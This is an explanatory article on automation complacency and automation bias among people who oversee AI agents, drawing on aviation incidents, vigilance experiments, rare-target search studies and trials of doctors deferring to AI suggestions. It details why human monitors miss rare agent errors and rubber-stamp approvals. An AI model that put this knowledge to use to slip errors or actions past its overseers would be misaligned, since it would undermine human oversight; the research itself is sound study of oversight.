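# Automation complacency in the human oversight of AI agents

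## What automation complacency is, and what people who oversee AI agents do

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires, so that people notice its failures late or not at all. The term comes from aviation, where pilots had begun to supervise autopilots for much of a flight instead of steering by hand. It now also applies to people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on files, programs, websites or accounts.

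In both settings, someone has to catch the mistakes of a system that is nearly always right. Suppose an agent pays a firm's supplier invoices and gets one payment in 200 wrong. At forty invoices a month, the person overseeing it will encounter an error about once every five months. Until an error occurs, every check confirms what the agent did, so someone who approves everything unread has the same record as someone who reads every line.

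The operator is the person who supervises an automated system and can stop or correct it, not the company that deploys it. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can inspect, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. How much protection oversight gives depends heavily on the detection rate, which is the share of the system's errors that the operator catches.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

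For example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the month's forty invoices. The agent opens the firm's mailbox, matches each invoice to an order, enters it in the accounts and sets up a bank transfer. One invoice is forged. It has a real supplier's name, a genuine order number and the right amount, but the bank account belongs to a fraudster. The agent compares amounts and order numbers but doesn't check the account number against the one on file.

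The bookkeeper can approve actions one at a time. Before each transfer, the agent sends a permission prompt, a request for approval that shows the payee, the amount and the account number. The prompt contains nearly everything the bookkeeper needs to catch the forgery, but the supplier's old account number is in another program, and thirty-nine of the forty prompts are legitimate. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to such prompts as they repeat.

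Approving a plan takes less time. The agent proposes to collect the invoices that arrived this month, match each to an order, and pay the matching ones into the account printed on the invoice. A careful bookkeeper might question the last step, but the plan doesn't show any actual invoices, so the bookkeeper has to imagine how the method could go wrong, for example by paying a forged one.

A bookkeeper who watches the run instead sees the agent's steps scroll past as they happen and can press a button to stop it. The forged invoice is on screen for a few seconds and looks like the other invoices. Because the bookkeeper doesn't have to respond to anything, a lapse of attention leaves no record.

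The bookkeeper may instead review the result, a table of forty rows, each marked "matched and paid". The forged payment is now a silent defect, an error in finished work that passes the visible checks and raises no warning. The bookkeeper can spend all afternoon reopening every invoice, but the money has already left the account.

Many arrangements combine these forms, and software limits can supplement any of them. The bookkeeper can dismiss a soft block, such as a warning about a new account number, but cannot lift a hard block, such as a ceiling on payments to new accounts.

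### Not looking, and looking and agreeing

Definitions of complacency vary. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, draws three features from these definitions: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and the system performs worse as a result. Under the first feature, a bookkeeper whom nobody asked to check an automated system's payments is not complacent. The second requires anyone who uses the word to say how much checking would have been enough, and researchers disagree about how to set that level. The third adds a consequence that an observer can record, such as a payment to a fraudster or a forgery found a week late.

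Automation bias, a related failing, is using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a bookkeeper lets all forty of this month's invoices through because the agent, which usually flags suspicious ones, has flagged none. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the agent labels a genuine invoice a duplicate and advises rejecting it, and the bookkeeper does so although the delivery notes show two deliveries.

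Two bookkeepers might both approve the forged payment for different reasons. One presses "approve" during a phone call without reading the account number. This failure to look is complacency. The other opens the invoice, sees that the number differs from last month's, and assumes the agent must have checked it. This is deference, which means accepting a machine's answer without testing it. People can also defer without looking, so the first bookkeeper has arguably done both. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because printing new account numbers in red might help the first bookkeeper but probably not the second, who had already seen that the number was different.

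Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. A person can look at a figure without taking it in.

### Aviation, and the grounding of the Royal Majesty

The word "complacency" entered safety research through incident reports. In 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme that collects confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. Analysts applied this definition, which describes a state of mind, to reports written after something went wrong. In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called for experiments on complacency, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an influential one in 1993.

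Two years later, a cruise ship accident provided an unusually well-documented case, recorded mainly in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated enough that the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver then fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and from then on displayed SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. Over more than 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest until it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles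 from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that supplied the electronic map, so the two were bound to agree. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver had switched modes, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so the alarm didn't sound. An independent radio receiver, the Loran-C, had the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately checking the GPS against it. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters SOL and DR, though they knew what the letters meant. The officers made an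 omission error by taking the alarm's silence as proof that the position was correct, and the error lasted most of the voyage.

In the final hours the officers were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display", even as contrary evidence appeared. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck. His relief, the second officer, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He no longer lacked information, but he preferred the display to the reports of people standing a few metres away.

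The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with the second officer's inaction, the cruise line's poor training, and defects in the bridge system's design and procedures. Complacency does not appear in that finding. According to the report, the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable service from the GPS, which would explain the missing cross-checks.

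### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), twelve years before the grounding. The paper is mainly about process plants, where computers were taking over control from people. According to Bainbridge, designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient. They cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

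Human attention limits monitoring. In the laboratory vigilance studies that Bainbridge drew on, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor the alarm closely either if it has worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Something close to this happened with the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

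Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who steps in suddenly has to act on very little information. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would have no chance to acquire those skills.

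A more basic difficulty underlies these, and better training cannot remove it. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

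The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies these points to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them and may step in, but some fit better than others. The half-hour limit concerns someone staring at a source on which little happens, so it applies more to a bookkeeper watching a run than to one with a finished table, who can stop, go back and open the invoices. The point about skill applies more directly, since a bookkeeper who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer know what a suspicious one looks like. "Impossible" is too strong for the forged invoice, which anyone with the supplier file could catch. The word is more accurate when a person asks an agent for work that they could not have done themselves.

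### The dispute over "folk models"

Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the idea of complacency, and some researchers think safety science would be better off without it. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people too easily apply it to situations outside its original scope. They proposed studying characteristics of performance and putting less weight on states of mind that a researcher can only infer.

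The Royal Majesty case illustrates their concern. It is circular to say that the officers missed the letters on the GPS screen because they were complacent if the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the letters. The NTSB's details explain more, and engineers can address each of them: a one-second chirp, a receiver out of sight of the console, and an external alarm that the installer never connected.

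Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, had already argued that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. On that view, the officers' trust in the map was partly an adaptation to a bridge built around it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object more broadly to treating people as components of a work system.

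In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier papers, defending the related concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance, so claims about them are falsifiable.

The same defence works for complacency if an experimenter decides in advance how often a person ought to check a display. The experimenter then records how often they do, plants a fault and counts how many people find it. A seeded error is a known error placed in the work for this purpose or to keep the operator's detection rate up. The results could then disprove the prediction that people check a reliable system too little. Complacency also has some theory behind it. *A connectionist model of complacency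 and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of human performance that reproduces the basic effect and the influence of task complexity and of periodically returning control to the operator. Although a label alone could not reproduce these known results, doing so is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

This answer seems good for the laboratory but helps much less after an accident, when the investigator usually sets the standard already knowing which letters on which screen mattered. A firm that blames its bookkeeper's complacency for the forged payment still has to say how many prompts the bookkeeper faced that day, what each one showed, and how long a proper check would have taken.

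## Why people stop watching a machine that usually works

Laboratory experiments can answer such questions because researchers decide when the machine fails and can record how often people check it. These experiments suggest a simple sequence. When a machine takes over one of several jobs an operator is doing at once, checking the machine takes time from the other jobs. Each check that finds nothing wrong builds trust and makes the next one seem less worthwhile, so the operator checks less often, and eventually the machine fails between checks.

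If a fault stays visible for *d* seconds and the operator glances at the screen every *T* seconds, with *T* longer than *d*, the chance of looking while the fault is visible is *d*/*T*. If a forged invoice is on screen for five seconds, a bookkeeper who looks every ten seconds has an even chance of looking while it is there, and one who looks once a minute has a one-in-twelve chance. The detection rate will be lower still, since people don't notice everything they look at.

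*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk for NASA, described a model of where people look. People look at a display more often if it is conspicuous, if they expect something to happen on it, and if it serves a valuable task. They look less often if it takes effort to reach. Reliable automation makes people expect fewer events, but it doesn't make the task less valuable. The model predicts that people will rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits off to one side, even if they think it important. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty, behind the officers' console, was such a display.

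### Three tasks and an imperfect monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. The researchers tested 40 people in two experiments on a computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the main set-up, with 24 adults.

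Participants had three tasks running at once in separate windows. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which the computer monitored. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer moved off centre. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it in four seconds. When it missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared.

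For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

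People caught 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability alternated. If participants noticed every fault they looked at, those rates would correspond to checking the gauges about every 30 seconds in the constant group and every 12 seconds in the alternating group. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did from the second block onwards. The experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

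The instruction to attend to the other two tasks doesn't explain why the constant group caught fewer failures, because both groups had the same instructions. The group that caught more failures also steered and managed fuel about as well as the constant group, which could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at either task.

The second experiment removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the computer was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and a reliable computer made people miss them only when they also had other tasks to do.

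The level of reliability made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes (56.25% reliability) overlooked about as large a share of them as people whose computer missed two (87.5%). People stopped watching even a machine that failed almost half the time. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and the view becomes fixed if the device keeps behaving in the same way. On this account, reliability that stays constant makes people complacent, and alternating reliability kept them from settling into a view. However, the comparison between the two reliability levels rested on small subgroups and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

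An attentive operator can more than make up for a worse machine. If a computer catches 87.5% of malfunctions and a person catches a third of the ones it misses, together they catch about 92%. The computer whose reliability alternated caught 72% on average, but with a person who catches 82% of the ones it misses, the combined rate is about 95%. The researchers found that combined performance was better with the alternating computer, most clearly after the automation shut down.

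An agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong is 99.5% reliable, which is far outside the range they tested. In 1992 they suggested, by extrapolation, that complacency could also limit performance when automation is 99% to 100% reliable.

### A single failure, and where people looked

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested something closer to such a machine by having the automation fail only once in a session. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss the experiment in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Only about half the participants noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do and the computer was monitoring the gauges. Most noticed it if they monitored the gauges by hand, or if the gauges were their only task. A single failure is also closer to real work, because participants get no second chance and have no earlier failure to learn from.

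Neither experiment recorded where people looked, but *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) did, in a simulation with experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. The controllers had an aid that detected conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload as long as it worked. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which is fairly direct evidence that people miss failures because they check the display less often.

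People can miss a fault even when they are looking at the gauge that shows it, so looking elsewhere cannot be the whole explanation. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the engine gauges on the steering display, so that participants could hardly steer without looking at them. The participants still missed faults that the automation had failed to catch, because they looked at the gauges without taking in the readings.

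So moving the account number to the middle of the screen might not be enough to make the bookkeeper check it. A system that logs how long an invoice stayed open, or even where the bookkeeper looked, could record a check that never happened.

### Competing work and long waits

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had looked for complacency before these experiments and found little sign of it. Their participants watched a simulated air traffic display with or without an automated aid that pointed out conflicts. The aid failed once early in the session and once late, and participants who had it detected the conflicts about as well as those who did not. This was probably because they had nothing else to do, which would fit the 1993 finding that people detect failures well when monitoring is their only task.

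People also catch fewer automation failures when their workload is high, as Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*. They asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm puts something on the screen to question. They also spread their attention almost evenly over the displays throughout the experiment, as if they trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. If people supervise several AI agents in the same way, the least reliable agent will get no more scrutiny than the others.

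Incident reports suggest that distraction also stops people from monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which people had lost track of the situation. The most common error was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were occupied with a landing-gear light while the aircraft slowly descended. Drivers using automation also become less aware of the road if they take up other activities, and highly automated cars make this easier, according to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014).

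Attention can also lapse when an operator has no other task. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people reacted more slowly and had explored the display less in the seconds before the change. The study had only twelve participants, all aged 24 to 31, and its waits were far shorter than those of a bookkeeper who watches an agent for months between errors, usually while doing other work.

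### Expertise, practice and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. In an experiment by Riley that Gawron describes, pilots could sort characters into letters and numbers themselves or use an automated aid. A third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

Wickens argues that operators respond worst to a machine's first failure because they don't expect it at all, and that afterwards they know the machine can fail. That gives trainers a reason to let people experience failures before they start work. But people in the 1993 experiment who had encountered failures from the first block still missed most of the later ones, so knowing that a machine can fail doesn't guarantee that someone will keep watching it.

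People also don't readily notice when a machine becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which 60 people used a decision aid whose reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report it if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%. This is a problem for firms that use AI agents, because a software update could make a good agent slightly worse.

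In the research that Parasuraman and Manzey review, how much people say they trust a machine is only weakly linked to how closely they monitor it. A firm therefore cannot reliably find its complacent operators by asking them about trust. The link may be weak partly because people answer a questionnaire about the machine in general, whereas how often they look at it depends on what else they are doing at the time.

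Personality questionnaires have done somewhat better. Gawron describes a 2001 NASA study in which 40 students filled in a 20-item scale of "complacency potential", covering attitudes to everyday devices such as cash machines, and then ran a flight simulation. High scorers monitored the automated task worse than low scorers, but they were also worse at steering, which they did manually. Scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, so the scale may partly measure general absent-mindedness.

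*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* suggests that explaining the basic effects may not require much of a theory of personality. Its simulated operator is a network of simple units that learn from examples, and it too does worse when the automation's reliability is constant than when it varies. Learned expectation is therefore a plausible explanation for the 1993 result, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

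### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss rare errors when no machine is helping them. Psychologists discovered this in visual search, where someone looks through images for a target such as a weapon in a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target was present without making it harder to see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises their result as a miss rate of 7% when half the images contained a target, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

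This matters most for a bookkeeper who reviews finished work. Even if they opened every invoice and didn't trust the agent at all, they would miss a larger share of forgeries when forgeries are rare than when they are common.

Researchers have since repeated the finding many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from everything else, but people wanted much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The shift was 1.8 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true shift could be smaller. More than half of the eligible comparisons were missing because the original studies had not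 published enough data.

People also stop searching too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research that attributes many misses to searchers answering "nothing there" before they have looked at the target. Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that after pressing the same key repeatedly, people press it before they can stop themselves. Someone who clicks "approve" all day may do the same.

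Expertise made no measurable difference in the analysis by Caruso and colleagues. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The second session was obviously a test, which may also have made them more careful.

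Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of images, more often than the invoice agent's one error in 200. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game where players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity, since players had seldom seen the rarest items before, just as a bookkeeper may never have seen a forged invoice.

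The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. They warn that such experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces where nobody gets immediate feedback. Many people who oversee agents don't get it, since a forged payment may be discovered only weeks later, but people who never learn what they missed also have no reason to look harder.

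### Handing over more of the job

How people handle a failure also depends on how much of the work the machine does. Researchers divide that work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as a machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. An agent that only marks suspicious invoices has a lower degree of automation than one that decides which invoices to pay and pays them.

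Wickens compares such a system to a tree: "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". He bases the comparison on a meta-analysis that he and three colleagues published in 2014, covering 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Performance in normal operation improved as the degree of automation rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. Rank correlations run from −1 to +1 and show how consistently one thing rises or falls as another rises. In the nine experiments that measured how well people coped when they had to take over from failed automation, performance worsened as the degree of automation rose, with an average correlation of −0.34.

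The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only six experiments crossed it, and not all of them measured breakdowns, so the figure is rough. The researchers attribute the result to people remembering and understanding a situation better when they choose the actions themselves. People also seemed to know less about the state of the system as automation increased, but this effect was weak.

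Wickens describes an experiment in which participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles, using three camera views. They worked by hand, followed an orange guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line for them. After several hours of practice and six trials with accurate guidance, the experimenters entered the wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and made the collision warning fail. The autopilot had given the best results when the guidance was correct, but gave the worst when it was wrong. The line alone had helped in normal use and did little harm when it was wrong; participants steering along it were still watching where the arm went.

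A second experiment tested 48 people with air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts, and it worked perfectly until it sent an aircraft towards another one. This first failure caused a large drop in performance, but the drop was much smaller among participants who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. The display gave them the facts they needed to judge the aid's recommendation.

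It is unclear how far these results apply to complicated workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that cannot be inferred from their parts. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. None of the experiments involved an AI agent, and most of the machines did one narrow job, whereas an agent that pays invoices takes over all four stages, from reading the mailbox to making the transfer. If the pattern holds for agents, a firm gives up some protection when it lets the agent choose the payments, even if the bookkeeper can still stop them.

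## Why people accept a machine's answer over their own judgement

A bookkeeper who has seen the new account number on the forged invoice may still defer to the agent, and inattention cannot explain why. Psychologists offer several explanations. Accepting an answer saves the effort of working one out. People may credit the machine with authority and assume that it knows something they don't. Its answer may act as an anchor, pulling their own estimate towards it. They may also feel that they share responsibility with the machine, and so try less hard. In a review of the research, Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to choose ineffective remedies, since training, a popular remedy, doesn't address every cause.

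The explanations predict different behaviour. If people defer to save effort, they should do so less when someone pays them for correct answers or shows them the evidence. If they defer to the machine's authority, the same advice should carry less weight when it comes from a person, or from a machine that has visibly failed. If the machine's answer acts as an anchor, it should matter less to people who have already written down their own answer, and it should often move a judgement only part of the way towards the machine's. If people feel they share responsibility, they should try less hard when a colleague is also on duty, and harder when they alone must answer for the result.

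### Following the computer against the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

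The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and students with the aid missed 41% of those, while students without it missed 3%. It gave wrong instructions for the other six, and students followed them 65% of the time even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 events on average, and students without it to 84. Those with the aid got about eleven more right on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the other twelve. This count weights every event equally, which would be a poor way to score a bookkeeper, because one forged invoice can cost more than many routine mistakes.

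After the task, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at just over 80% when it was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said that the aid made them more accurate or reduced their responsibility, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Because they also said this after the task, some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

People can follow a computer's wrong instruction because they don't check the gauges, or because they check them and believe the computer anyway. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. Each student made 18 choices and was told each time how reliable both sources were. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed whichever source was more reliable.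 In a scenario about a car fault, 69 students also showed no overall preference.

Skitka concluded that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they failed to check them. This supports the effort explanation, but people given the written scenarios were spared the effort and also told how far to trust each source. A machine's authority probably matters most when people have to guess how far to trust it.

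Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also raises the possibility that a pilot who has not followed events closely will doubt their own grasp of the situation before they doubt the machine. Similarly, a bookkeeper who notices an unfamiliar account number might assume they missed the supplier's letter about it.

### A second person on watch

A firm might respond by having two people approve each payment. Skitka tested a similar arrangement with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, using the same simulator and a similar aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

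On average, participants missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss only about 10%. A second person should therefore have made a large difference, unless the two tended to miss the same events or the co-pilot hardly watched.

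People tend to try less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Perhaps people also loaf when their partner is a computer. The result for pairs fits that idea, but the co-pilot being busy with arithmetic would explain it equally well. In either case, a firm shouldn't assume that a second signature doubles the checking, especially if the second approver has other work and sees the same "matched" label.

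### Doctors who have to look at the evidence

Radiologists have to examine an image to grade it, so they cannot easily skip the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. They graded 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

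| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' results are close to those of someone who accepts four out of five suggestions, whether they are right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists evidently used their own judgement too, but still graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any suggestion. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the size of the effect may be different with a real product.

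In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. These false markings influenced less experienced readers more. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the markings. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

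The inexperienced readers' ratings shifted along the whole scale of suspicion, as anchoring predicts. But readers would also have become more suspicious if they had treated the marking as one more piece of evidence, which can be sensible. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a grade, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An agent's answer can therefore lead people to re-examine the evidence or only reassure them, and the record of the final decision may look the same in both cases.

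Written advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

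In the health newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel reports that three of the six cases contained the errors, and that the group exposed to them scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the other group. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specified that the reviewers scoring the answers would not know which group a physician was in. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 23 points. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from right advice.

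The physicians' deference could change. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 72 physicians, who reasoned better when a rating of each LLM suggestion's likely accuracy appeared beside it.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Medical cases are hard, and a doctor may have good reason to think the machine knows more. But in three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) found that people also defer on short puzzles they could work out for themselves. Each of the seven puzzles had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

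In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and then adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was set to give the correct answer and 32% of those on which it was set to give the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

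The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure, which exaggerates it because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They regard it as broader than automation bias, and propose that AI now acts as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Their experiments record which answers people adopted but not how much they thought first, so the results can be explained without a third system. Most of the results could equally count as commission errors of the kind Skitka measured.

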